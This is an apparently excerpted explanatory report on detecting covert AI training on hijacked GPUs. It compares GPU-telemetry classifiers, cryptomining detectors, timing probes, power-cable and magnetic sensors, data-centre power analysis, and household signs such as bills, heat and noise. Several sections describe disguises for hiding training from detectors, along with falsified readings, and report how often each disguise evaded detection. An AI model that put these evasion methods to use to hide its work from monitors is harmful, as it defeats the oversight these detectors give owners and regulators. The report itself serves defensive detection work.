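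The classifier's perfect score also applies only to programs in its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari left every run of one undisguised workload out of training and then tested the classifier on that workload, average accuracy was 97.6%. This figure is more relevant to home computers, which run many programs that no study has included, but it may still overstate the accuracy there.

### From one card model to another

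A classifier trained on only one consumer card transferred badly to data-centre cards, where its accuracy was often below 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. Accuracy was also lower when transferring between consumer cards than between data-centre cards, where it stayed above 90%. Even when tested on the same card, the classifier trained on the laptop's RTX 4050 reached only 95.1% accuracy on new workloads.

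Training on several card models largely solved this problem. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight card models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% whichever one was left out, including all three consumer cards. They conclude that single-card transfer doesn't matter for governance, because a regulator can collect readings from many kinds of card. An antivirus vendor could do the same, and from far more computers.

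The pool would have to be much broader than the study's, though. The RTX 3060, one of the two most common cards among Steam users in November 2026, is an Ampere card, and the study's only Ampere cards were data-centre models. The study also included no cards from AMD or Intel, whose telemetry comes through different software. The tests on pooled data left out one card model at a time but not the programs that ran on it, so the classifier could already have been trained on those programs running on other cards. A home detector would have to handle an unfamiliar program on an unfamiliar card, and the study doesn't report a test of that combination.

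### Disguised runs

The 421 disguised runs belong to 20 families of strategies for making training resemble other work. For five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises against the current classifier and then retrained it on the results. A classifier trained only on undisguised work detected between 0 and 100% of the disguised training, depending on the family. Once retrained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

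An intruder might use a disguise the vendor has never seen, so the more important test leaves out one whole family of disguises at a time. Mean detection in this test was 95.2%, or 92.2% when it included families that the attackers had designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Averages for individual families ranged from under 50% to 100%.

These means give every family the same weight, but an intruder won't choose a disguise at random. The low end of the range is therefore a better guide than the mean when the intruder is skilled. However, disguises slow training, and some might slow it so much that the run is no longer worth the risk.

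Rahman and Tajdari describe an attacker having the classifier as a disaster for governance, comparable to someone infiltrating the agency and stealing a copy. With home security software, attackers would normally have a copy, because they could get one by installing the product. The vendor could keep the classifier on its own servers and have customers' computers send in their readings, but an attacker could still run test jobs and see which ones raised an alarm. The results for attackers who knew the classifier are therefore the ones to use for a home product.

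The classifier worked better on servers with several cards, because cards that share a job also exchange data in recognizable patterns. There it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training from unseen families. On single cards, as in most home computers, it missed an average of 6.2%, not counting the attackers with inside knowledge. All these tests used genuine readings, but an intruder with full control of a computer might be able to falsify them.

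### Detectors built for mining

Research on detecting cryptocurrency mining is older, and its reported results are even better. *SoK* (2021), a survey of work on cryptojacking, found that nearly all published classifiers detected close to 100% of cases in the laboratory. Because the scores are so uniformly high, they are little help in judging which classifiers would work on customers' computers, and it matters more which innocent programs the tests included.

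In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 of the main processor's counters ten times a second on two laptops. The laptops either mined one of 11 currencies or did one of 11 other demanding tasks, such as 3D rendering, video calls, scientific simulation and running the game *Team Fortress 2*. Five seconds of readings were enough for near-perfect classification. But all the miners ran on the main processor, and the researchers assumed that an attacker would always mine at full speed, because mining more slowly reduces the profit.

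After their processor counters failed to find mining on a graphics card, Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth (2023) added readings from the card itself in *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs*. They then detected 99.86% of graphics-card mining, with a negligible effect on the computer's speed. According to Tanana, the added readings were fan speed, temperature, power, memory utilization and GPU utilization. Four of these five are also among the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari use to detect training.

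A mining detector may not catch training, depending on what it learned to treat as innocent. NVIDIA's *Morpheus Models* lists a classifier for detecting cryptomining and other malware on graphics cards, and its example of harmless work is AI training. If the classifier works as intended, it will not flag an intruder's training run. This is reasonable in a data centre, where most training is legitimate, but not on a receptionist's laptop. NVIDIA acknowledges in its instructions that mining looks similar to other valid workloads. The classifier also processes each set of readings separately, without the history that Rahman and Tajdari's second stage depends on.

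Tanana's detector might mistake training for mining. Its fixed rules count a program as a miner if it keeps the card's utilization high and steady and fills nearly all the memory. A training run that fills the card could meet all these conditions. The mistake would still alert an owner that something is misusing the card, but nobody has tested whether it happens, and Tanana leaves the problem of mining alongside a training job to later work. One innocent program, the benchmark FurMark, had the same high and steady utilization as the miners, and only the memory readings distinguished it from them.

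The November 2026 traces by Benda and colleagues seem at first to distinguish training from mining much more clearly. Their training program drew 349 watts at nearly full utilization, while their miner drew 87 watts at 0% utilization, with the card's clocks running fast throughout. They describe this combination as characteristic of mining code.

But the miner was a stand-in that computed no hashes. It ran the same kind of matrix multiplication as the training program, with different scheduling. NVIDIA defines 0% utilization as the card running no calculations during the sample period, and a real miner can't earn anything that way. Tanana's three reference miners never fell below 85%, so a rule based on fast clocks and zero utilization would have missed all of them. The training program was also a stand-in, with no backward pass, optimizer update or data to load. The traces show how power,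 heat and clock speed respond to a load, but they aren't useful for telling real training from real mining. The 36 mining runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection are better evidence, although the study doesn't give a separate error rate for them.

Benda and colleagues also ran into a problem that a home detector would face. In early tests they shared the card with other users, and their recordings of an "idle" card showed 99% utilization because someone else's job was running. NVML's readings for the whole card combine the activity of all the programs on it. If an intruder trains a model while the owner is playing a game, the detector gets only the combined readings, and none of these studies measured how well a detector would work in that case.

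### One reading on a million home computers

Suppose a security company installs Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on a million home computers, 1,000 of which are secretly training a model. The classifier checks one 30-second window of readings from each computer while the training jobs are running. At a detection rate of 98.9%, it flags 989 of the 1,000. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it also flags about 30,600 of the other 999,000. So only about 3% of the roughly 31,600 alarms are correct.

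The study reports a precision, the share of alarms that are right, of 97.4%. The same classifier has a lower precision in the example because training is much rarer there. In the study, 867 of the 1,404 runs were training, so an alarm had a good chance of being right before anyone looked at the readings, whereas only one computer in a thousand is training in the example.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, one thirtieth of the measured value. The classifier gives each window a probability of training, so the company could raise the alarm threshold and accept more missed cases. The collection's 537 innocent runs are too few to confirm a rate of 0.1%. Confirming it would take about 3,000 innocent runs, typical of home use, without one false alarm.

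The measured rate may also be too high or too low for home computers. Only 34 of the 537 innocent runs were of an idle card, whereas a home card is nearly idle for most of the day. If nine in ten computers had an idle card when the reading was taken, and the classifier never flagged those, the false alarms would fall to about 3,060 and a quarter of all alarms would be correct. But many of the remaining computers would be running games, and the study reports no error rate for games.

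### What repeated windows can repair

A detector can combine results from many 30-second windows before deciding, since a day contains 2,880 of them. How the company combines them matters a great deal. Sounding an alarm whenever a single window looks like training would be unworkable, because if each window had an independent 3.06% chance of a false alarm, about 98% of innocent computers would trigger one within an hour.

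Requiring several windows to agree works much better, at least in theory. The table shows the results for the same million computers under two assumptions. The first is that every error is random and independent. The second is that 1% of innocent computers run a program that always looks like training, and the other errors are random.

| Windows that must all raise an alarm | Infected computers flagged | Innocent flagged, all errors accidental | Alarms that are right | Innocent flagged, 1% always look like training | Alarms that are right |
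|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 30,600 | 3% | 30,600 | 3% |
| 2 | 978 | 935 | 51% | 10,400 | 9% |
| 3 | 967 | 29 | 97% | 10,000 | 9% |

Under the first assumption, a minute and a half of readings solves the problem. Under the second, the third window helps very little, and adding more would not help either, because the 10,000 remaining computers are running something that the classifier consistently mistakes for training.

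Rahman and Tajdari's own results suggest that the second assumption is closer to the truth. They tried windows from 5 seconds to 2 minutes long, and accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0% for all lengths from 15 seconds upward. If most errors were momentary, a window four times as long should have removed many of them. Most of the errors probably come from particular runs that look wrong throughout.

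The same applies to missed cases, because the table assumes that the classifier misses an infected computer only by chance, but a successful disguise works in every window. More windows do help against a job that runs only some of the time, since the detector has more chances to catch it running. A rule that requires consecutive windows to agree loses some of this advantage, so a company would do better to count how many windows in a day look like training.

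A different remedy for persistent false alarms is to identify the programs that cause them. If security software on the same computer identifies the program using the card as Blender, for example, the vendor can add Blender to the classifier's examples of innocent work or exempt it by name. Exemptions are risky because an intruder can run code inside a trusted program, as the Mehcrypt cryptojacker did with Notepad. Retraining the classifier is safer but requires readings from many real homes, including those of people who play games.

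Neither remedy helps with owners who train models on purpose. If one owner in 500 does so, a million home computers would include 2,000 used this way, twice the number of infected ones, and more readings would only confirm that they are training. A computer's history can help separate some of these owners from victims. An owner who has trained models every weekend for a year is a less urgent case than one whose card was idle every night until last Tuesday and has run at full power from midnight to six ever since.

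## Measurements taken from outside the machine

The classifiers described so far get their readings from software on the same computer as the training job, and an intruder who controls the computer may control that software too. In a late-2026 case called REF3364, Elastic found cryptocurrency miners on three GPU servers where the intruders had falsified the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a better classifier would not solve this problem, because a false reading can be identical to a reading from a legitimate job.

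An owner who doubts a card's readings needs a measurement that the intruder can't alter. The owner can give the card a task from another computer and time the answer, or place a sensor near the wires that supply the card with power.

### Timing a card's answers

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studies what an outsider can infer when both the computer and its graphics card may give false reports. A second computer sends the card a calculation and measures how long the answer takes. The answer is easy to check but slow to produce, so a card busy with something else will return it late.

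A hash puzzle took longer on a T4, an older data-centre card, when a small language model was running on the same card, and longer still when the model had 7 billion parameters. Puzzles made of matrix multiplications slowed down in the same way on an H100.

Another test measures memory instead of speed. The outsider fills 60 GB of the H100's VRAM with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on the data. If the data has moved to the computer's main memory, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer to arrive. This delay revealed a 72-billion-parameter model, which left too little VRAM for the data.

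These tests can show that something is using the card, but not that it is training a model. The programs running alongside were language models doing inference, and a game might delay the answers just as much. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds and give no false-positive or false-negative rates. Running the puzzles continuously uses power and slows down legitimate work, and the memory test takes up most of the VRAM, which would make a home card useless for many games. The tests are more useful for checking a card's own readings. If the readings show an idle card but its answers keep arriving late, the readings are probably false.

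### Current and its magnetic field

A desktop graphics card gets most of its power through a 12-volt cable. Power is voltage times current, so a card that draws 360 watts through the cable needs 30 amperes. Because the voltage stays nearly constant, the current rises and falls with the card's workload.

Every electric current produces a magnetic field around its wire. For a long straight wire, the strength of the field is

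B = μ₀I / (2πr),

where I is the current, r is the distance from the wire and μ₀ is a physical constant. At 6 cm from a wire carrying 30 amperes, the field is 100 microteslas, about twice as strong as the Earth's. At 24 cm it is 25 microteslas. The field around a real cable weakens faster than this, because the current returns through neighbouring wires and the two fields partly cancel. The Earth's field is nearly constant, so a sensor can ignore it and record only the changes.

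A magnetic-field sensor can sit outside the computer's case, but a current probe has to go around the cable itself. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil in which a changing current induces a voltage. They closed it around only the wires that carry current to the card, because including the return wires would have cancelled the signal. A steady current induces no voltage in the coil, so this probe can measure how the current fluctuates but not how many watts a card draws on average.

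Both kinds of sensor can take readings far more often than NVML does. To detect a rhythm, a sensor must take at least two readings per cycle. A sensor that takes one reading a second therefore can't detect anything that repeats more often than every two seconds, while one that takes 38,400 can detect rhythms of up to 19,200 cycles a second.

### Detecting mining with a $3 sensor

MagTracer, the mining detector built by Xiao and colleagues, uses a magnetic-field sensor that costs about $3. The complete prototype, including a Raspberry Pi computer to process the signal, cost about $40. It attaches to the outside of the case and has no network connection, so a remote intruder can't switch it off or change its readings.

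Mining produces a recognizable magnetic signal because the card starts its hashes in large batches. A GTX 1080 Ti has 28 processing units, each with room for about 800 hashes at once, so a batch contains about 22,400. At 33 million hashes a second, the card starts 1,473 batches a second. Each batch causes a small pulse in the current, and the sensor recorded a peak near 1,500 cycles a second. The peak disappeared when the researchers removed either the calculations or the memory reads from the mining program.

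The peak's position depends on the card, so MagTracer estimates it from the card's specifications. Without this step, the average detection rate fell from 98.6% to 90.0%, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.31% to 2.42%.

The tests covered 12 NVIDIA cards and two from AMD, including the RTX 3060, still one of the most common cards in home PCs. Detection ranged from 92.1% to 100% depending on the card, with a false-positive rate below 0.7% on all of them. The classifier needed one second of signal for each decision. It was trained on Ethereum-type mining, but on the GTX 1080 Ti it also detected at least 98% of mining of six other currencies, including Ethereum Classic and Ravencoin. Monero was not among them, and a sensor tuned to the graphics card's power cable would probably miss it because most Monero mining runs on the main processor.

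AI training accounted for 13 of the 80 innocent tasks and 9,204 of the 57,820 innocent recordings. Xiao and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for training, but even if every false alarm had come from it, MagTracer would have mistaken only about 2% of the training recordings for mining. A cheap sensor can therefore distinguish training from mining, at least for programs like those in the tests. But MagTracer classes training as harmless, so an intruder who switched from mining to training would no longer set off the alarm.

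A classifier trained only on the GTX 1080 Ti performed worse, detecting an average of 83.3% of mining on the other 13 cards and only 49% on the RTX 3070. The sensor worked at up to 24 cm from a metal case and 28 cm from a plastic one. Xiao and colleagues also ran mining alongside other programs on the same card. When a demanding game or graphics benchmark slowed the miner by more than about four-fifths, detection fell below 50%. An intruder's job is therefore hardest to detect while the owner is playing a demanding game, though it also makes little progress then.

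### The optimizer update as seen from the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp built a detector for training itself. They put their probe on the power cable of one H200, a data-centre card, and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The 930 recordings break down as follows:

| Work on the card | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Training all the parameters of 17 language models | 170 |
| Training only a small set of added parameters | 170 |
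| Training with several batches per optimizer update | 170 |
| Inference with the same 17 models | 170 |
| 25 non-AI workloads | 250 |

The models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters. A two-stage random forest, similar to Rahman and Tajdari's, was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

The optimizer update is the easiest part of training to recognize, and inference has no such phase. The forward and backward passes keep the card's cores busy. In the update, the card reads each parameter with its gradient and running averages, does a little arithmetic, and writes the results back. The cores spend most of this time waiting for memory, so the current is lower and steadier, and its remaining fluctuations are mostly slow.

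With the 16 bytes per parameter described earlier, updating a billion-parameter model moves about 28 GB into and out of VRAM, which would take about 60 milliseconds on a home card that moves 450 GB a second. A probe on the power cable would record the whole shape of this dip in power draw, which NVML averages away.

The detector can work with far fewer than 10 million readings a second. Almost all of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still 94.6% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second. MagTracer's rate is nearly the same, so a sensor as slow as the $3 one might be fast enough to detect training. Nobody has tried this, and a sensor outside the case picks up more interference than a probe around the cable.

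The 97% also depends on which workloads the study included. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. A home card that processed many batches between updates could go longer than five seconds without one, so a detector would need longer recordings. The inference recordings covered processing prompts but not writing answers. Prompt processing is closer to training in its arithmetic intensity, but writing an answer is limited by memory speed, as the optimizer update is, so a detector might confuse the two in ways this test couldn't reveal.

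The non-AI workloads were mostly single operations, such as sorting numbers or copying memory, and an idle card. They included no games, 3D rendering programs or cryptocurrency miners. The study is good evidence that measurements at the power cable differ between training and inference, but it provides little evidence about false alarms on a gaming PC.

### Disguised runs at the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 runs in which they disguised training as inference, using four strategies on all 17 models. The table gives the share that the detector recognized as training. The ranges are 95% intervals for the variation between models.

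| Disguise | Detector that had learned no disguises | Detector that had learned the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing inference with training of added parameters only | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an additional detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Training on some disguises helped the detector recognize others, as it had in Rahman and Tajdari's work. The hardest case to detect combined inference with a small set of trainable parameters. Optimizer updates are shorter when there are fewer parameters to train, and here the update took about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of the five-second recording. The random forest used statistics for the whole recording, so such a short event barely changed them.

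The additional rule searches for the event directly. It compares the signal's lowest point with its typical level and checks whether the fluctuations there are mostly slow, which distinguishes an update from a pause in the card's work. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on their original recordings. When they calibrated it on some recordings and tested it on others, it raised the false alarm rate, by about 2.5 percentage points in one version of the detector. They also designed the rule for this disguise, so the 98% doesn't show how well it would work against an unanticipated one.

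All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69% in the examples that Gargiulo and Kulp measured. Using the card's own readings, Rahman and Tajdari detected a disguise of the same general type, the hardest they tested, only 42.6% of the time. The comparison favours measuring at the cable, but Rahman and Tajdari's attackers knew how the classifier worked, while Gargiulo and Kulp did not tune their disguises against the detector. Their recordings are public, so others can now try that tuning.

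### The rhythm of a data centre

Putting a probe on every card is a lot of work in a building with thousands of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes measuring the whole building's power instead. When many cards train one model in the ordinary way, they all draw less power at once while they exchange gradients, so the total rises and falls with every training step, about once a second.

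The rhythm is not perfectly regular. Every step has to wait for the slowest card, and overheating or a congested network can change the pace for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a drifting tone. It works as follows:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, compute how strong each frequency is compared with the others.
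3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump between them.
4. Raise an alarm if the average score along the path exceeds a threshold.

Training produces a strong tone whose frequency changes slowly, so a smooth path that follows it scores well throughout. Inference is modeled as fluctuations spread over many frequencies, so no smooth path scores well for long.

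The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A simpler test based on a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady pace, but only 23% when the pace drifted moderately.

All of these results come from power readings that Kimpson and colleagues simulated with a mathematical model. They have not yet tested the method in a real data centre. They based the training part of the model on published measurements, but the inference part, which determines the false-positive rate, is their own and has not been compared with real readings. Real inference can also be rhythmic, for example when servers process a large stack of documents in equal batches. Even the power controller of a single A100 card produced a slow rhythm when its load varied. The detector finds a regular schedule of work, so someone still has to establish whether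 the work is training.

The meter can be simple, but it must be fast. In the simulations, it needed to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because a full second includes both the high and low parts of a typical training step, and averaging hides the difference between them.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at 46 strengths in all. The method detected at least 95% of runs in 43 cases. Only making the training steps highly irregular hid most runs, and the most effective version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods.

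Watching for longer makes this disguise less effective. For each five-minute period, the researchers compute p, the share of innocent periods with a score at least as high, and convert it into a factor of 1/(2√p). A score that only one innocent period in 100 would reach gives a factor of 5, while an average score gives about 0.7. They multiply the factors and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000, as it would after five factors of 5 in a row. If the periods are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is below 0.1%.

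This caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% looked so much like legitimate work that more time would not have helped. In a small training experiment, the same disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach a given result. These detection rates, like those for the undisguised runs, come from the simulated data centre, and rates in a real one could be higher or lower.

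### Who could install the sensors

Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson and colleagues, wrote for inspectors who suspect the operator of a data centre. Their sensors have to work even if someone with physical access to the building tampers with the cables or installs equipment that smooths the power supply. A hijacked machine is an easier case, because its owner wants to catch the intruder and the intruder is usually far away. The owner can decide where the sensors go and record what normal work looks like.

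A company with its own GPU servers is in the best position to use outside measurements. At the prototype's price, MagTracer's hardware for 1,000 servers would cost about $40,000, which is small compared with the price of the GPUs. In a room with more than 30 servers, MagTracer detected 97.4% of mining with no false alarms. The company would need different software to detect training, and that software would be most useful on servers that should never be used for training, such as those used only to answer customers' questions.

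A company could also compare sensor readings with what the server reports, without classifying the work. If the server's own readings show an idle card while its cable carries 25 amperes, those readings are false. An ordinary power meter for each server would be enough for this check.

A cloud provider can put sensors on the machines in its building, but its customers can't. Measuring the whole building is a poor way to find one stolen account. In most of the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the hidden run had 90% of the computing power, and the smallest share they tested was 20%. A stolen account with eight cards in a building with 10,000 cards would have less than 0.1%, among many legitimate training runs, each with its own rhythm. Meters on individual racks or servers would be much more suitable.

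Few homes will have such sensors. The owner would have to buy one and mount it close to the computer, and the classifier would have to be trained on the computer's graphics card. MagTracer was not tested on laptops, where the graphics chip has no separate power cable. At MagTracer's average false-positive rate, an alarm triggered by every suspicious second would go off about 270 times a day on a computer that had not been hijacked.

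The once-a-second rhythm doesn't help detect training in homes either. A GPU training alone doesn't pause to exchange gradients, and Kimpson and colleagues found that a single A100's power draw varied by only about 0.4% with each step, or 1.5 watts out of 370. That variation is far too small for a household meter to distinguish from the power use of other appliances.

Pooling home computers doesn't restore the rhythm if they rarely synchronize. If 1,000 cards each varied by 1.5 watts in unison, the total would vary by 1,500 watts. If their timing were independent, the variations would mostly cancel, leaving about 47 watts out of 370,000. Cards that synchronized after every 500 local steps of 0.8 seconds each would share a rhythm only once every 6 minutes and 40 seconds, far too slowly for a detector tuned to a cycle of about a second. The computers would also be in 1,000 different homes,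 with no single power meter measuring them all.

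## Electricity, heat, fan noise and slowdown at home

Owners of hijacked PCs can notice higher electricity bills, stuttering games and, if they are in the same room, extra heat or fan noise, all without special equipment such as a magnetic sensor. These signs are more useful when they are large and have few other likely explanations.

### What training adds to the electricity bill

A graphics card's power reading leaves out the rest of the computer. To measure the total, Rahman and Tajdari plugged their RTX 5080 desktop into a smart plug that reports the power drawn from the wall. They recorded the plug and the card together, once a second, during 49 workloads. For the 13 undisguised ones, the best straight-line fit was

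wall power = 0.97 × card power + 76 W.

The formula has a typical error of 38 watts and works only for a busy computer. At idle, the desktop drew 48 watts, of which the card reported 22, but the formula would give 97. The other parts also draw more power when the computer is busy.

If training keeps the card at 300 watts, the computer draws about 367 watts, or 319 more than at idle. That adds 7.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, or 230 kWh in 30 days. A job that runs only eight hours a night adds 77 kWh a month, or 88 kWh if the computer would otherwise have been asleep.

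The average American home used 865 kWh a month in 2024, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics office. Training around the clock would raise that by about a quarter. The effect varies by state, as EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* shows. The table's last two columns are calculated for an extra 230 kWh.

| Average home in 2024 | Monthly use | Price per kWh | Increase in use | Added monthly cost |
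|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 865 kWh | 16.5 cents | 27% | $38 |
| Indiana | 901 kWh | 14.77 cents | 26% | $34 |
| Connecticut | 695 kWh | 28.75 cents | 33% | $66 |
| New York | 571 kWh | 24.43 cents | 40% | $56 |

Prices have risen since. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives a national average home price of 18.16 cents per kWh in August 2026, which would make the added cost about $42. Homes without air conditioning or electric heating can use far less electricity than the American average, and the job would double consumption in a flat that normally used 230 kWh a month.

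An owner might still blame the weather for a higher bill. Electricity sales to American homes were 7.9% higher in August 2026 than a year earlier, and individual households vary much more than the national total. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that the average home in the Pacific states would use 660 kWh a month in the summer of 2026, up 4.4% on the previous summer. An extra 230 kWh a month is about eight times that increase, but someone who has just bought an air conditioner would have little reason to suspect the computer.

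Short jobs barely change an electricity bill. Adapting the one-billion-parameter model from earlier, which takes about half an hour, would add 0.16 kWh, or 3 cents at the August price. Training it from scratch for 46 days would add about 350 kWh and $64, spread over two or three bills.

Some disguises increase the electricity bill. In ordinary AI and scientific workloads, the power measured at the wall was 68 to 80 watts higher than the card's own reading. In four of the disguise families that Rahman and Tajdari tested, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because the disguise kept the main processor busy. At the same card power, such a run would draw roughly 100 to 160 watts more from the wall than an undisguised one. The household meter records this extra power, but the nine readings from the card don't include it.

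### What a household meter can show

A smart electricity meter typically records a home's energy use every 15 to 60 minutes. The training job in our example adds 0.08 kWh to each 15-minute reading. If every training step takes 0.8 seconds, that reading covers 1,125 steps, and the meter stores only their total, so the reading doesn't show the rhythm of the steps. A ten-second pause to save a checkpoint would lower the job's contribution to the reading by only about 1%.

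The meter shows when the extra energy was used, which a monthly bill does not. If a refrigerator and a few devices on standby draw 150 watts overnight, training would raise each 15-minute reading from about 0.04 to 0.12 kWh until morning. The increase is much harder to pick out during the day, because a 3-kilowatt kettle running for three minutes uses 0.15 kWh, nearly twice what the training job uses in 15 minutes.

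A steady rise in electricity use at night is a reason to look for something left running. It isn't enough to identify a computer as the cause, let alone a particular program, because a dehumidifier or a cryptocurrency miner could produce the same readings.

Faster instruments closer to the computer reveal more. In *AI Load Dynamics*, Li and Li (2025) used an oscilloscope to measure the current in a workstation with an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. They measured it near the card and at the power supply's input while the workstation trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters.

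When the program saved a checkpoint, the card's current fell from near its peak to near idle within milliseconds. In one detailed trace it swung between almost zero and 25 to 30 amperes, which would be up to 360 watts at 12 volts. Energy stored in the power supply smoothed some of these changes before they reached the wall. But between ordinary batches, Li and Li say, a card often still draws 60 to 70% of its peak power.

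Inference also produced fast swings in current. When a language model with 8 billion parameters received a request, the current rose to 20 to 25 amperes in under 200 milliseconds, then dropped within tens of milliseconds when the work ended. The most detailed measurements of training cover checkpoints and a deliberate interruption, not hours of ordinary steps. A sudden drop in current is therefore weak evidence of training unless it recurs at intervals consistent with checkpoints. A smart plug that takes one reading a second could record a ten-second checkpoint pause, but not changes that last milliseconds.

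### Heat and noise

Almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat in the room. The extra 319 watts is about as much heat as three people give off sitting still. If a small closed room loses 50 watts for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings, the job would eventually warm it by about 6°C. An open door would make the rise much smaller. In winter, a thermostat may turn the radiator down by the same amount, leaving the room no warmer.

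The card soon settles at a steady temperature, but this varies so much with the cooler that no single value is suspicious for every card. In 2013, hidden software on the PCs of people who used a gaming service called ESEA mined Bitcoin on their graphics cards. One player's card reached the high 60s or low 70s Celsius, which he considered hot for that card, according to WeLiveSecurity's *PC game service admits to serving up Bitcoin mining malware* (2013). Another player told the games site Kotaku that his GTX 560 Ti had reached 93°C. The L40S described earlier stayed at 66°C near its power limit, so a cooler card may be doing just as much work. Comparing a card's temperature with its own usual temperature when nobody is using it is more informative.

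Noise may be easier to notice than temperature. Many current graphics cards stop their fans when the chip is cool and restart them under load, so a desktop that is normally almost silent begins to whir. By a common engineering rule, doubling a fan's speed adds about 15 decibels, and people generally hear a 10-decibel increase as a doubling of loudness.

Noise also depends heavily on the cooler. In *ESEA busted for bitcoining*, a discussion on a hardware forum, one user wrote that he would have noticed if his old GTX 295 had kept running after a gaming session, because its cooler was so loud. He added that silent coolers existed. He was guessing about what he would have heard, and even a loud job may go unheard if it runs at night in an empty study.

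Mining can sound and feel much the same as training, depending on the coin:

- Ethereum-type mining may make the card's memory very hot while the processor cores draw less power than they would in training. If the desktop's card drew 200 watts instead of 300, the computer would use 222 watts more than at idle, or 160 kWh a month.
- Bitcoin mining, which the ESEA software did, keeps the processor cores busy and needs hardly any memory. Its heat is therefore closer to that of training.
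- Monero mining usually makes the main processor's cooler speed up, while the graphics card's fans may stay still.

An owner who hears the graphics card's fans when no one is using the computer can mostly rule out Monero mining on the main processor, but can't tell by the sound whether the card is training a model, doing another kind of mining, or running a game that someone forgot to close.

### Slower games and video

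If another program takes half of a graphics card's time, a game's frames may take twice as long to produce, cutting the rate from 60 frames a second to 30. Puspa and Chowdhury (2025) measured a loss of this size in *GPU in the Blind Spot*. They ran the cryptocurrency miner T-Rex in the background on an RTX 2060 while the card analysed several video streams, as it might in a roadside traffic system. The frame rate dropped by 50%, and power use rose by up to 90%.

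The rise in power suggests that video analysis alone left part of the graphics card unused. A demanding game may already draw close to the card's power limit. Adding a training job would then barely raise the electricity bill or the fan noise, and the owner would mainly notice the game running more slowly.

An average frame rate can also hide brief freezes, which are the most annoying part of the problem. If 59 frames take 16 milliseconds each and the next takes 200, the average is still about 52 frames a second, but the picture visibly freezes. Training could cause such freezes when the graphics card has to finish a long calculation before it can draw the next frame. No published test has measured how often this happens when a hidden training job runs alongside a game.

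Running out of VRAM can be worse than sharing the processor cores. A game that needs 6 GB leaves 2 GB free on an 8 GB card, but training parameters added to a compressed 7-billion-parameter model takes nearly 5 GB. One of the programs may crash, or the system may move some of the data to the computer's main memory. A card that reads its own VRAM at 450 GB a second might read main memory at no more than about 32 GB a second, so a game that repeatedly uses the moved data will stutter. A miner that needs little memory may not cause this problem, but one that fills the card, as XMRig did in Tanana's tests, could cause more trouble than training does.

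### How much slowdown people tolerate

Before cryptojacking existed, researchers who wanted to borrow idle computers for science had to work out how much of a machine's resources they could use without annoying its owner. In *Measuring and Understanding User Comfort With Resource Borrowing*, Gupta, Lin and Dinda tested 33 people, mostly engineering students. Each participant used Microsoft Word, PowerPoint and Internet Explorer and played *Quake III* while a background program took up processor time, memory or disk capacity. They pressed a key when the computer became uncomfortable to use.

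In the main test of processor time, the background load rose gradually over two minutes. Under a load of c, a program that needs the whole processor runs at 1/(1 + c) of its usual speed. The table shows the average load at which people complained, excluding those who never did.

| Task | Average load at complaint | Speed left for a busy program |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 4.35 | 19% |
| PowerPoint | 1.17 | 46% |
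| Internet Explorer | 1.20 | 45% |
| *Quake III* | 0.64 | 61% |

People typing in Word noticed very little, because Word needs only a fraction of the processor. Across all tasks, the background program could take about 35% of an otherwise idle processor before 5% of people objected. Experienced *Quake* players complained at lower loads than typical players, so gaming PC owners are probably better than most people at noticing unauthorized training. Gradual slowdowns are also harder to notice than sudden ones. In PowerPoint, nearly everyone tolerated a higher load when it rose gradually.

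*Quake* players also pressed the key to complain in 19 of 62 two-minute control runs, in which the background program took no processor time. In the gradual test, the load took about 17 seconds to reach the level at which 5% of *Quake* players objected. If the complaints in the control runs were spread evenly over time, about 5% of players would have complained in the first 17 seconds anyway, so the earliest complaints in the gradual test may have had nothing to do with the borrowed processor time. Games and web pages stutter for many reasons, so an owner may ignore a stutter caused by an intruder.

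The study used computers with 2 GHz Pentium 4 processors and didn't test graphics cards. Belkin, Gelernter and Cidon (2019) tested them in *The Risks of WebGL*, using web pages that mined Monero in the browser. They asked 100 volunteers to keep such a page open on their own computers for ten minutes while doing other things. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, got a miner that ran on the main processor, and the other half got one that ran on the graphics card. In the processor group, 60% reported a slowdown, compared with an average of 15% in the graphics-card group.

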